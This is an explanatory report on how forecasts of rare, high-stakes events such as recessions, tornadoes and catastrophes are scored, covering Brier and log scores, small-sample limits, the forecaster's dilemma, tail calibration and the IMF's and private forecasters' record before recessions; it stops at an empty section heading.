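# How reliable are institutional forecasts of rare, high-stakes events?

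## What these forecasts are and how they are scored

Institutional forecasts are predictions that public bodies, firms and expert panels issue for other people to plan by. A finance ministry bases its budget on a growth forecast, and a city uses a hurricane forecast to decide whether to evacuate. Most forecasts concern ordinary outcomes like next year's inflation, and anyone can check them against results many times. Forecasts of recessions, banking crises, wars, large earthquakes and reactor accidents are harder to check because even a long record contains only a few of these events. Such events also do far more damage than a small error in an inflation forecast.

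### Who forecasts, and in what form

A forecast can take one of three forms. A point forecast is a single predicted value, such as growth of 2 percent next year. A probability forecast gives the chance that a defined event will happen by a defined date. A density forecast gives probabilities for the whole range of possible values.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments and monitors its members' economies, publishes mostly point forecasts, with a single number as the headline. Its *World Economic Outlook, October 2025* (2025) put world growth in 2026 at 3.1 percent. By July 2026 the forecast was 3.0 percent, with 3.4 percent for 2027, according to the summary in Portugal Global's *Global Economy in Crosscurrents of War and Technology*. The IMF also discusses what could go wrong. The October 2025 edition has a separate box on the risks around its baseline, and in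 April 2026 the IMF called the duration, intensity and scope of a war that was pushing up energy and food prices "inherently unpredictable".

Central banks publish projections of inflation and output, and several draw them as fan charts, which plot a density forecast. They also collect other people's forecasts. A New York Fed questionnaire, for example, asks respondents for the 1st and 99th percentiles of their expectations for US growth in 2026. Respondents give one value that they think growth has only a 1 percent chance of falling below, and another that they think it has only a 1 percent chance of exceeding.

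The US *Survey of Professional Forecasters* (SPF) contains all three forms. The American Statistical Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research started it in 1968, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia took it over in 1990. Each quarter the panelists give point forecasts of growth, unemployment and inflation. According to the Philadelphia Fed's *Data Files*, they also state the probability that real GDP will decline in the current quarter and in each of the next four. Finally, they assign probabilities to ranges of annual growth, with 11 ranges in the Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026).

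Intelligence agencies mostly express their judgments in words such as "likely" or "remote", which some agencies define as ranges of percentages. Evaluators need a number for each word before they can score these judgments. Weather services issue both yes-or-no warnings and probabilities, such as the chance of rain. Expert panels on AI, the newest of these bodies, ask researchers when AI systems will reach some milestone or how likely a catastrophe is. They sometimes also ask superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments.

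### Why accuracy misleads: the tornado forecasts of 1884

Counting how often forecasts come true is a badly misleading way to grade forecasts of rare events, as meteorologists have known since the 1880s. Murphy (1996) describes an early case in *The Finley Affair*. From March to May 1884, Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast, usually twice a day, whether conditions favored tornadoes in each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. His pooled results were as follows.

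| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 (hits) | 72 (false alarms) | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 (misses) | 2,680 (correct negatives) | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right on 2,708 of 2,803 occasions, or 96.6 percent. Two months after he published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that someone who forecast "no tornado" every time, without looking at a weather map, would have been right 98.2 percent of the time. Correct negatives far outnumber all the other entries in the table, and they are easy to get.

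Finley still did better than chance. Gilbert calculated that scattering 100 tornado forecasts at random over the same occasions would produce about 1.8 hits (100 × 51 / 2,803), whereas Finley got 28. After subtracting the hits expected by chance, Gilbert gave him 0.216 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A few weeks later, the philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a different measure. He took the share of tornadoes that Finley forecast (55 percent) and subtracted the share of tornado-free occasions on which he forecast one anyway (2.6 percent), which gives 0.523. The same forecasts score 0.966, 0.523 or 0.216, depending on the measure. A user who cares about false alarms would look at the share of Finley's tornado forecasts that were wrong, which was 72 percent according to CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research body.

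The base rate is how often an event of a given kind has happened in the past. It depends on the reference class, the set of past cases used to calculate it. Across Finley's whole table the base rate is 51 in 2,803, or 1.8 percent, but in Murphy's monthly breakdown it is 1.5 percent for April and 2.5 percent for the eight-hour forecasts in May. Base rates for other rare events also vary with the reference class, and there is usually more than one defensible choice.

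The outcomes themselves may also be uncertain. Finley acknowledged that his 800-odd reporting stations could not cover the territory. He forecast nearly twice as many tornadoes as observers reported, and Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, thinks the thin network is the most likely reason. Some of the 72 false alarms may have been tornadoes that nobody saw.

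### Scoring a stated probability

Finley's forecasts were yes or no, but a forecast of a 30 percent chance of rain is neither right nor wrong on any one day, so it must be scored differently. The standard method comes from the US Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) worried that scoring systems encourage forecasters to hedge by stating whatever earns the best score instead of what they believe, and he wanted a score that wouldn't.

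The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. It runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. (Brier's own version added up the gaps for "rain" and "no rain" and so ran from 0 to 2. Older figures need halving.) Honesty pays for a simple reason. Suppose an event really has probability q and the forecaster says p. The expected score is

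q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster cannot change the second term, and the first is smallest when p equals q. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. The US National Weather Service has long used a slightly modified version of the score for its rain forecasts, according to *A new measure of forecast skill using the Brier score* (1988).

The main alternative is the log score, the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is also strictly proper (Gneiting and Raftery 2005, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*). Scores closer to zero are better, and a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens scores minus infinity.

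The choice between the Brier score and the log score matters a good deal for very rare events. Suppose an event has a true probability of 1 percent and a forecaster always says 0.1 percent, understating the danger tenfold. Compared with a correct forecast, the expected Brier score worsens by less than 1 percent, from 0.0099 to just under 0.0100. The expected log score (in natural logarithms) worsens by about a quarter, from −0.056 to −0.070. Brier scores therefore do little to distinguish an institution that puts a catastrophe at 1 in 100 from one that puts it at 1 in 1,000.

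Low Brier scores are also easy to get when the event is rare. A forecaster who gives tornadoes a 0 percent chance on all of Finley's 2,803 occasions gets a Brier score of 0.018, which looks excellent. Gneiting and Raftery warn against comparing scores from different sets of situations, since some are easier to predict than others. A score is informative only when compared with the score of a rival forecast, or of a simple rule, on the same cases.

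### Calibration and resolution

The usual simple rule is to forecast the base rate every time. Brier showed that a forecaster who cannot tell one occasion from another can do no better than this.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: when a calibrated forecaster says 10 percent, the event happens about one time in ten. Resolution is how far the forecaster's probabilities separate the cases in which the event happens from those in which it does not. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who later wrote the history of the Finley affair, showed that the Brier score splits exactly into these two qualities and a third term:

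Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base-rate uncertainty.

The derivation, which *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out step by step, starts by grouping the forecasts by the probability stated. In group k the forecaster says pₖ, the event happens with frequency qₖ, and the group makes up a share wₖ of all cases. By the same algebra as above, the average score within the group is (pₖ − qₖ)² + qₖ(1 − qₖ). Write ȳ for the overall base rate. Averaging the second part over all groups gives ȳ(1 − ȳ) minus the spread of the group frequencies around ȳ, and so

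Brier score = Σwₖ(pₖ − qₖ)² − Σwₖ(qₖ − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ).

The last term depends only on the events and equals the score of a forecaster who always states the base rate. Another forecaster beats that score only when their resolution exceeds their calibration error (*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, 2013). Meteorologists call the calibration term "reliability", which is confusing because a high value means poor calibration.

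In a made-up example that illustrates these terms, GDP declines in 14 of 100 quarters. This base rate is realistic, since Lahiri and Wang, in *Evaluating Probability Forecasts*, count 20 declines between late 1968 and mid-2004, also 14 percent of quarters. Forecaster A gives a 14 percent chance of a decline every quarter. Forecaster B gives 40 percent in 20 of the quarters, 8 of which bring a decline, and 7.5 percent in the other 80, 6 of which do. Forecaster C picks out the same 20 quarters but is overconfident, giving 70 percent for those and 2 percent for the rest.

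| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Base-rate uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| B | 0 | 0.017 | 0.120 | 0.104 |
| C | 0.020 | 0.017 | 0.120 | 0.124 |

A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but A's forecasts are useless as a warning because they never change. Although B's score is only slightly better, its forecasts are worth more to someone who has to decide whether to prepare for a decline. Suppose preparing costs 1 unit and prevents the whole loss of 4 units from a decline. Preparing then makes sense whenever the probability of a decline is above 25 percent. Over the 100 quarters, A's client never prepares and loses 56 units, while B's client prepares 20 times, suffers 6 unprepared declines and loses 44. If B's client turned the forecasts into yes-or-no predictions at 25 percent, they would be right in 82 quarters. Someone who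 never predicted a decline would be right in 86, which is the same problem Finley's critics pointed out.

C's forecasts contain as much information as B's but score worse than A's. If a user notices that events C puts at 70 percent happen 40 percent of the time, and events C puts at 2 percent happen 7.5 percent of the time, the user can relabel C's forecasts and obtain B's. Relabeling will not help A. Zhu and Ebert, two weather researchers, point out more generally that statistical correction can repair calibration but cannot create resolution. The correction also needs enough past cases, which is a serious obstacle when the event is rare.

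*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) shows that other strictly proper scores split in the same way as the Brier score. Forecaster B also beats forecaster A on the log score (−0.348 against −0.405). Real forecasts can behave like A's. Lahiri and Wang found that the SPF's longest-range recession probabilities passed calibration tests but did no better than the base rate.

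### What a missed recession proves

Critics often judge economic institutions by their point forecasts, which give the middle of a range of possible outcomes but not how wide the range is. If an institution predicts growth and a recession follows, the forecast was wrong, but the institution may still have judged the odds of a recession correctly.

The SPF reports the two side by side. In the third quarter of 2026, the panel's median forecast was that GDP would grow at an annual rate of 2.1 percent in the second quarter of 2027. The same panelists gave, on average, a 22.0 percent chance that GDP would fall in that quarter. These forecasts are consistent. If the possible outcomes follow a bell curve centered on 2.1 percent, with a standard deviation of about 2.7 percentage points, then 22 percent of the curve lies below zero. *November Survey of Professional Forecasters on GDP Growth* (Chinn,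 2026) describes a similar result for the November round, with continued growth and a low probability of decline.

The same logic applies to recessions, though a recession is more than a one-quarter fall in output. The National Bureau of Economic Research dates US recessions afterwards, and cross-country studies often define a recession as a year of falling output. Suppose an institution forecasts 2 percent growth for each of 50 countries and gives each a 10 percent chance of recession. If five of them go into recession, the point forecasts have missed all five, even though the 10 percent probability matched the share of countries that had one.

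Point forecasts can hide even good resolution. A median forecast drops below zero only when the forecaster thinks a decline is more likely than not. Forecaster B never puts the chance of a decline above 40 percent, so B's median forecast would show growth in all 100 quarters and miss all 14 declines, just as A's would. B gives warning of declines and A does not, but they would get the same score if they were judged only by whether their point forecasts predicted the declines.

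This defense of the institutions is weaker than it may seem. When an institution publishes only a central forecast, nobody can tell whether it saw a 20 percent or a 2 percent chance of recession, so it cannot claim afterwards that it had the odds right. If that forecast is a median and showed growth before every recession, the institution never considered any of those recessions more likely than not. Perhaps nobody could have done better, but users who were waiting for the forecast to turn negative got no warning.

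## How much a track record can show about rare events

A weather service can check its rain forecasts on hundreds of days a year, but a forecaster of banking crises may wait decades for a single crisis. How much a record proves depends largely on how many separate cases it contains, and judging forecasts of rare events takes many cases.

### What a quiet record proves

Suppose an event has never happened in n cases. Its probability could still be above zero, but the record does set a ceiling on it. If the event has probability p in each case, and the cases are independent (the outcome of one does not change the odds in another), the chance of seeing no events at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent ceiling is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

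(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the ceiling is about 3/n. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it when a trial ends without serious side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a version for other confidence levels. At 99 percent, the 3 becomes 4.6.

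These ceilings are high. A country that has gone 30 years without a banking crisis can rule out only an annual risk above roughly 10 percent, or one crisis a decade. It would need 3,000 years without a crisis to show that the risk is below 1 in 1,000 a year. The rule also assumes that someone would have noticed the event. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects, and the same question applies to Finley's thin network of tornado observers.

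It takes even more data to tell two low rates apart. Suppose one institution puts the annual chance of some event at 1 percent and another puts it at 2 percent. A tester starts by assuming that 1 percent is right. The tester accepts a 5 percent risk of rejecting that figure wrongly, and wants an 80 percent chance of rejecting it if the truth is 2 percent. The standard formula gives

n = [1.645√(0.01 × 0.99) + 0.842√(0.02 × 0.98)]² / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 800,

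where 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on a bell curve with 5 percent and 20 percent of the area beyond them. In 800 cases, a 1 percent rate produces 8 events on average and a 2 percent rate produces 16. Luck typically moves these counts by three or four in either direction, so with many fewer cases the two rates would often produce the same count. A single country would need eight centuries of annual data.

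### Events that arrive together

Pooling 50 countries over 16 years gives 800 country-years, but they are not independent, although the formula treats them as if they were. Many countries went into recession in 2009, mostly because of the same global financial crisis. For a researcher estimating how often such crises happen, those recessions are closer to one observation than to dozens.

Survey statisticians correct for this with a standard formula, in which m cases with an average correlation of r with one another carry about as much information as m/(1 + (m − 1)r) independent cases. With 50 countries and an illustrative correlation of 0.2, each year provides as much information as 4.6 independent cases, and the 800 country-years are equivalent to 74. Adding more countries would barely help, because at that correlation a year can never provide more information than 1/r, or five, independent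 cases. Adding more years would help, but collecting them takes time.

The correction also matters for a record with no events. When 50 countries go ten years without an event, the ceiling on the annual risk is 0.6 percent if the countries are fully independent, but 26 percent if they always move together, because the record then contains only ten cases.

Clustering can also make a good forecaster look bad. Imagine that every year has a 10 percent chance of a global slump that puts all 50 countries into recession, and that no recessions happen otherwise. A forecaster who gives each country a 10 percent chance every year is perfectly calibrated. But about a third of decades will have no slump. In those decades the forecaster will have issued 500 forecasts of 10 percent with no recessions, and will seem alarmist. In a year with a slump, the same forecaster will seem to have missed 50 recessions.

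Cases can also overlap in time. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes the usual method for comparing two economic forecasters, the Diebold-Mariano test, which averages the differences between their scores on each occasion and divides that average by its standard error. A forecast for four quarters ahead is affected by many of the same surprises as the forecasts issued just before and after it. The standard error therefore has to include the correlations between neighboring differences, which usually makes it larger. This works well when the record is long, but it is much less dependable when the record holds only one or two crises, because there is little data for estimating how the scores move together during a crisis.

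Recent studies still face this problem. In *Reaching the Tail*, Aadithiyan (2026) tested methods for forecasting US recessions on 65 months of data from 2020 onward. Only two of those months were recession months, and since the period includes the brief COVID-19 recession, they probably count as one event for judging the forecasts.

### A perfect forecaster and a cautious one

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and claim that no realistic track record could expose a forecaster who overstates tiny risks. They make this claim in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), as part of a case against basing AI policy on forecasts of rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event they are asked about, with these probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One forecaster always states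 the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1 percent, and so gives a one-in-a-million risk as 1 in 100. How many forecasts would it take for the perfect forecaster to have a 95 percent chance of scoring better than the cautious one?

Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that telling the two forecasters apart would take about a hundred million questions with the log score and about a trillion with the Brier score. Let e be the floor on the cautious forecaster's probabilities, here 0.01. The two forecasters differ only when the true probability is below e, which happens in a share e of all questions. On those questions, the cautious forecaster's expected score is worse by an amount proportional to e for the log score or e² for the Brier score. Averaged over all questions, the gaps are therefore proportional to e² and e³. Luck gives the score on each question a variance of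 about 0.1, so the average over N questions has a standard deviation of √(0.1/N). The gap is detectable only when this standard deviation is much smaller than the gap. N must therefore be on the order of 1/e⁴ for the log score and 1/e⁶ for the Brier score, or 10⁸ and 10¹² with a floor of 1 percent.

The algebra is correct, but the numbers are enormous mostly because the setup has the two forecasters predicting "two different sets of events". If an event with a 90 percent probability fails to happen, the forecaster who had it on their list gets a worse score even though the forecast was right. Nearly all of the noise in the comparison comes from questions like this, on which the two forecasters would have given the same answer.

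Forecasting tournaments usually put the same questions to everyone, and the Diebold-Mariano test also compares forecasts of the same events. In this case, the two forecasters get identical scores on 99 questions out of 100 and the luck on those questions cancels, so only the questions with a true probability below the floor affect the comparison. Narayanan and Kapoor do not work out this case. The calculation below is original to this report, so it appears in full.

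Take a question whose true probability p is below e. With the log score, the perfect forecaster gains about e − p on the cautious one if the event does not happen, and loses ln(e/p) if it does. Averaged over both outcomes and over all values of p between 0 and e, the perfect forecaster's advantage is e/4 per question, and its variance is also about e/4. After N such questions the total advantage averages Ne/4, with a standard deviation of √(Ne/4). The perfect forecaster has a 95 percent chance of being ahead once the average advantage reaches 1.645 standard deviations:

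Ne/4 = 1.645√(Ne/4), so N = 4 × 1.645²/e ≈ 10.8/e.

With the Brier score, the advantage per question is e²/3 and the variance is about e³/3, so the same steps give N = 3 × 1.645²/e ≈ 8.1/e. The results at a floor of 1 percent are:

| Questions | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions for each forecaster, all probabilities | about 100 million | about 1 trillion |
| Same questions, all probabilities | about 108,000 | about 81,000 |
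| Same questions, true probability below 1 percent | about 1,100 | about 800 |

Only five or six of the 1,100 rare events would happen, so the bell-curve approximation is rough and the number of events needed is probably somewhat higher, though still far below a hundred million. The Brier score also distinguishes forecasters much better than the tiny gaps between their scores suggest, because when they answer the same questions, the noise shrinks along with the gap.

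Narayanan and Kapoor begin with one forecaster who puts a risk at 1 percent and another who puts it at 1 in a million. If both gave these answers to the same 300 independent questions and none of the events happened, the rule of three would reject the 1 percent estimate at about 95 percent confidence. Their conclusion that a systematic overestimate of tail risks (the risks of very rare events) is "simply empirically undetectable" is therefore too strong as a statistical claim.

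In practice, a track record can show little about forecasts of rare catastrophes because there are too few similar, independent, resolved questions, and a better scoring rule would not supply more. A lender can find 1,000 loans that each have less than a 1 percent chance of default, but nobody has 300 resolved questions that resemble human extinction or a war between great powers, let alone 300 independent ones. Questions on other subjects are a poor substitute. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, a forecaster with an excellent record on elections would not persuade anyone that aliens were about to land.

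Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring encourages forecasters to overstate small risks, because the log score's penalty is unlimited only for those who give an event too little probability. The imbalance is modest for less extreme errors. Forecasting 1 percent when the true risk is 0.1 percent adds about half as much to the expected log penalty as forecasting 0.1 percent when the true risk is 1 percent. Under the Brier score, both errors add the same amount to the expected penalty.

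Narayanan and Kapoor also consider forecasters who are unsure of the probability itself. Suppose a forecaster finds 1 in a million, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 equally plausible. Under a proper scoring rule, the forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the average of the three, 0.34 percent. They suggest that the middle value, 0.01 percent, may be closer to what people mean by a true belief. That may be so, but someone weighing expected losses needs the average.

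### Judging forecasters on disasters alone

People rarely compare forecasters on hundreds of shared questions; they wait for a disaster and then ask who predicted it. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, newspapers celebrated the economists who had predicted it. If critics look only at the disasters that happened, the winning strategy is to predict disaster every time, a problem Lerch and colleagues call the forecaster's dilemma. Observers reported tornadoes on 51 occasions, and Finley had forecast them on 28. Someone who always forecast a tornado would have been right on all 51.

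Lerch and colleagues demonstrate the problem with 10,000 simulated outcomes drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A third of the variance comes from a signal that a skilled forecaster can see in advance, and the rest is luck. The perfect forecaster uses the signal correctly. The unconditional forecaster ignores it and always predicts the long-run average. The extremist sees the signal but adds 2.5 to every forecast. The table gives their average squared errors and log scores, with the sign of the log score reversed so that lower is better for both.

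| Forecaster | Squared error, all cases | Squared error, top 5 percent | Log score, all cases | Log score, top 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster over all cases but the best on the highest 5 percent of outcomes. This happens because extreme outcomes are mostly the result of luck. When the outcome is 2, the signal behind it averages only 0.67, so the perfect forecaster falls short by 1.33 on average, while the extremist predicts 3.17 and overshoots by 1.17. Nobody could have known in advance that luck would push the outcome so high, but a critic who picks the case afterwards is selecting one where it did.

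Lerch and colleagues show that if forecasts are scored only when the outcome exceeds some threshold, the forecaster's best strategy is to predict as though such an outcome were certain. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) makes the same point with the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday, prompting managers to ask whether the forecast was any good. If nobody checks the forecast on ordinary days, the forecaster faces no penalty for exaggerating.

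The dilemma also appears in real data. Lerch and colleagues compared four statistical models of US growth and inflation from 1985 to mid-2011. Over all quarters, the best model of growth had parameters and uncertainty that changed over time. When they looked only at the weakest quarters, about a tenth of the total, a simpler model with constant uncertainty scored best. When they looked only at quarters of high inflation, all four models absurdly seemed better at forecasting inflation a year ahead than in the current quarter.

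Denrell and Fang (2010), cited by Lerch and colleagues, found that economists in the Wall Street Journal's survey who predicted extreme outcomes well tended to do worse overall. Correctly predicting one rare disaster may therefore be a reason to trust a forecaster less, unless their other forecasts were also good.

The dilemma does not excuse every missed disaster. In the simulations it disappears when the signal is strong enough, because a skilled forecaster then gets the extreme cases right as well. It is most serious where events are hard to predict, and Lerch and colleagues suggest macroeconomics and seismology as likely examples. Evaluators can avoid it by using every case, including those in which nothing happened. A count of missed recessions, for instance, needs a count of false alarms beside it. Evaluators can also safely select cases by forecast, such as every forecast above 20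 percent, but they should not select them by outcome.

### Scores for extreme events

When a score averages over every case, ordinary cases dominate it, which is a drawback for people who care mainly about disasters. Statisticians have designed scores that give extra weight to extremes without rewarding exaggeration. One of these builds on the Brier score. For a forecast of growth, an evaluator can compute a Brier score for the event "growth falls below 1 percent", another for "growth falls below 0 percent", and so on for every threshold. Adding up only the scores for the thresholds of interest gives a weighted score that is still proper. In the simulation above, the perfect forecaster ranks first again under this kind of score, and the extremist ranks last.

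But the weighted scores do not extract much more information from the same record. Lerch and colleagues found that they were generally no better than ordinary scores at detecting which of two forecasts was superior. The weighted scores are also seriously flawed when a record contains no extreme events, because they then favor whichever forecast gave extremes less probability. In one experiment, extreme outcomes were fairly likely, yet as the threshold rose, two of the three weighted scores increasingly favored a forecast that understated their probability.

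Suppose a disaster has a true probability of 1 percent, and one forecaster says 1 percent while another says 0.1 percent. The chance of seeing no disasters in 50 independent cases is 61 percent. If none happens, the forecaster who said 0.1 percent gets the better Brier score and the better log score. Judging forecasters on a short record without disasters therefore favors those who understate the risk, just as judging them on a list of past disasters favors those who overstate it.

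Scores are also mathematically limited in how well they can assess forecasts of how large a disaster might be. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that proper scores can fail to distinguish between forecasts even when their far extremes differ by an arbitrarily large amount. For example, a forecaster could take a correct distribution of war deaths and mix in a one-in-a-million share of a distribution in which enormous wars are far more common. For large enough wars, the added part would account for most of the forecast probability, but the expected score would hardly change because the forecast is almost the same everywhere else. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, show that combining several scores does not solve the problem.

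Allen and colleagues propose checking calibration separately for extremes. Ordinary calibration checks ask where each outcome fell within its forecast distribution. One outcome in ten should land in the top tenth of its forecast, one in ten in the next tenth, and so on. A forecaster can pass this test and still be wrong about extremes, either because there are too few of them to affect the totals or because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Tail calibration adds two conditions for outcomes above a high threshold:

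- Occurrence: the outcomes should exceed the threshold about as often as the forecasts implied.
- Severity: when they do exceed it, the excesses should be spread across the range that the forecasts gave for them.

Both conditions are necessary. A forecaster may describe the severity of floods perfectly but estimate their frequency at a tenth of the true rate. Another may get the average frequency right but expect the worst floods in the wrong places, and so underestimate how severe those floods will be when they occur.

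Weather researchers have started to use these checks. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) applies them to forecasts of record heat because forecasts that are well calibrated overall can still be overconfident about extremes.

When a check finds an error, forecasters can try to correct it during training or afterwards. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) reports that training a model on a weighted score does not guarantee tail calibration, and suggests adding a direct penalty for errors in the tail. Wessel and Allen (2026), in *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration*, correct the forecasts after training. They divide the possible outcomes into regions, adjust the forecasts within each one, and rescale the probabilities so that each region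 is predicted as often as it occurred in past data. In a test on electricity prices, this made forecasts of negative prices much more reliable with almost no loss of accuracy elsewhere. But the method needs enough past outcomes in every region, so daily electricity prices suit it better than a record with only two financial crises, which is too few.

Other recent work deals with yes-or-no warnings, like Finley's in 1884, for which accuracy was a misleading measure. Weather researchers often use the critical success index, which divides hits by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms. (Finley would get 28/123, or 0.23.) Munim, Saiem and colleagues (2026), in *A Free Knob*, found that this index doesn't separate two faults when events are rare. A storm model can score badly because it puts storms in the wrong places, or because it makes correctly placed storms too weak to cross the threshold.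 The second fault is a calibration error and is easy to fix. When the researchers applied the same correction procedure to six forecasting systems, without changing which places each system ranked as stormiest, the system that had been behind moved ahead in 64 of 450 comparisons.

In *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, Nikolopoulos (2025) studies how institutions choose the probability at which to raise an alarm. He finds that if they choose the threshold that maximizes accuracy or another common measure, it moves toward always or never raising the alarm as the event becomes rarer. His alternative divides the share of events caught by a weighted measure of false alarms, with the weight set by the institution. In simulations, the threshold stayed stable even for events with a probability of one in a million. This depends on a value judgment, that missing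 an event does more harm the rarer the event is. The institution must also have a record of such events to estimate the share it catches.

None of these methods removes the need for data. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that evaluating rare events can take large samples even with suitable scores. Aadithiyan had only a small sample in his recession study. He wanted ranges that would contain the outcome six months ahead 90 percent of the time, but the standard method's ranges did so 68 percent of the time. Calibrating on the past months with the most varied errors raised this to 81 percent but made the ranges three times as wide. A stricter version of the test gave 97 percent, but there were too few months to clearly distinguish either result from 90 percent. When he applied the same methods to a simpler recession model, the ranges contained the outcome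 about 97 percent of the time or more, but they were 40 to 335 times wider than the full range of observed outcomes.

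## Growth forecasts before recessions

A single country has too few recessions to test its forecasters, so economists pool the records of many countries. An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, compared growth forecasts with actual growth in 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. They defined a recession as a year in which a country's output fell, which happened in 153 of the 1,306 country-years in their data, or 12 percent.

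The forecasts come from two sources. The company Consensus Economics surveys private analysts and publishes the average of their forecasts, called the consensus. The IMF publishes its forecasts every April and October. In the table below, any forecast of negative growth counts as a prediction of recession.

### The record from 1992 to 2014

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Hit rate | Share of recession calls that proved right |
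|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April, year before | Consensus | 5 | 148 | 8 | 3% | 38% |
| April, year before | IMF | 6 | 147 | 14 | 4% | 30% |
| October, year before | Consensus | 14 | 139 | 18 | 9% | 44% |
| October, year before | IMF | 17 | 136 | 11 | 11% | 61% |
| April, same year | Consensus | 84 | 69 | 27 | 55% | 76% |
| April, same year | IMF | 81 | 72 | 24 | 53% | 77% |
| October, same year | Consensus | 118 | 35 | 33 | 77% | 78% |
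| October, same year | IMF | 113 | 40 | 27 | 74% | 81% |

(A second breakdown in the paper implies 142 consensus misses in October of the year before, not 139. That would lower the hit rate to 7 percent.)

The consensus and the IMF each missed more than 95 percent of the recessions in their forecasts from April of the year before. By October of the recession year, they still missed about a quarter. These are point forecasts, so the misses do not prove that the forecasters misjudged the odds, but anyone waiting for a forecast of negative growth usually got it after the recession year had started.

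Like Finley's tornado forecasts, the early forecasts were right less often than always predicting that the event would not happen. In April of the year before, the consensus was right about whether output would fall in 1,150 of the 1,306 cases. Predicting growth for every country in every year would have been right in 1,153. The few early recession calls contained some information, because a recession followed 38 percent of them, about three times the base rate. But there were only 13 such calls, and even if they were independent, the true share could be anywhere from about 14 to 68 percent.

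In April of the year before a recession, both the consensus and the IMF predicted growth of about 3 percent on average, which was 5.9 percentage points too high. The average error shrank to about 5 points by October, 2 points by the following April and half a point by October of the recession year. The earliest consensus forecasts missed by 7.4 points in emerging economies and 4.7 in advanced ones. Even a forecaster who made the best use of the available information would show some of this error, because the average covers only recession years.

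Forecasters sensed trouble before most recessions, cutting the consensus growth forecast between April and October of the preceding year in 134 of the 153 cases. A user might therefore do better to watch for cuts than to wait for a forecast of negative growth. However, the paper does not report how often forecasts fell over the same months before years without a recession, so the rate of false alarms cannot be calculated from these figures.

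An and colleagues also split the record at the Great Recession, the global downturn of 2008–09. Their later group covers 2008 to 2014, including the downturn. The hit rates are as follows.

| Date of forecast | Consensus, 1992–2007 | Consensus, 2008–14 | IMF, 1992–2007 | IMF, 2008–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April, year before | 0% | 6% | 0% | 7% |
| October, year before | 1% | 12% | 1% | 19% |
| April, same year | 36% | 71% | 37% | 66% |
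| October, same year | 71% | 82% | 63% | 83% |

The improvement looks large, especially in April of the recession year, but much of it may come from the global slump of 2009. That year accounts for 40 of the 83 recessions in the later group, and the slump was already widely recognized by April. If the IMF predicted all 40 that April, it predicted only 15 of the other 43, or 35 percent, which is slightly below its earlier rate. The same calculation gives 44 percent for the consensus forecasts.

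The average consensus error in April of the year before also fell, from 6.3 points to 5.5, but only because more of the later recessions were in advanced economies (61 of 83, compared with 25 of 70), where errors are smaller. The error stayed at 4.7 points for advanced economies and grew from 7.2 to 7.6 for emerging economies.

Earlier studies reached similar results. Loungani (2001) examined consensus forecasts from 1989 to 1998 and called the record of failure to predict recessions "virtually unblemished". *Predicting When the Economy Will Turn*, a 2002 Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco letter by Prakash Loungani and Bharat Trehan, extended the data to 1999 and counted 72 recessions. Consensus forecasts had predicted two of them by April of the year before the recession, four by October of that year, and 50 by October of the recession year. These studies do not independently confirm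 the 2018 results, because Loungani worked on all three studies and many of the recessions are the same.

*There will be growth in the spring* (Ahir and Loungani, 2014) looks more closely at the Great Recession, using a larger set of countries. Consensus forecasts had predicted none of the 62 recessions of 2008 and 2009 by September of the year before each one. In September 2009, after the scale of the slump had become clear, they predicted that eight countries would be in recession in 2010, and three of them were. The recessions of 2011 and 2012 came largely as a surprise.

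### Private and official forecasters

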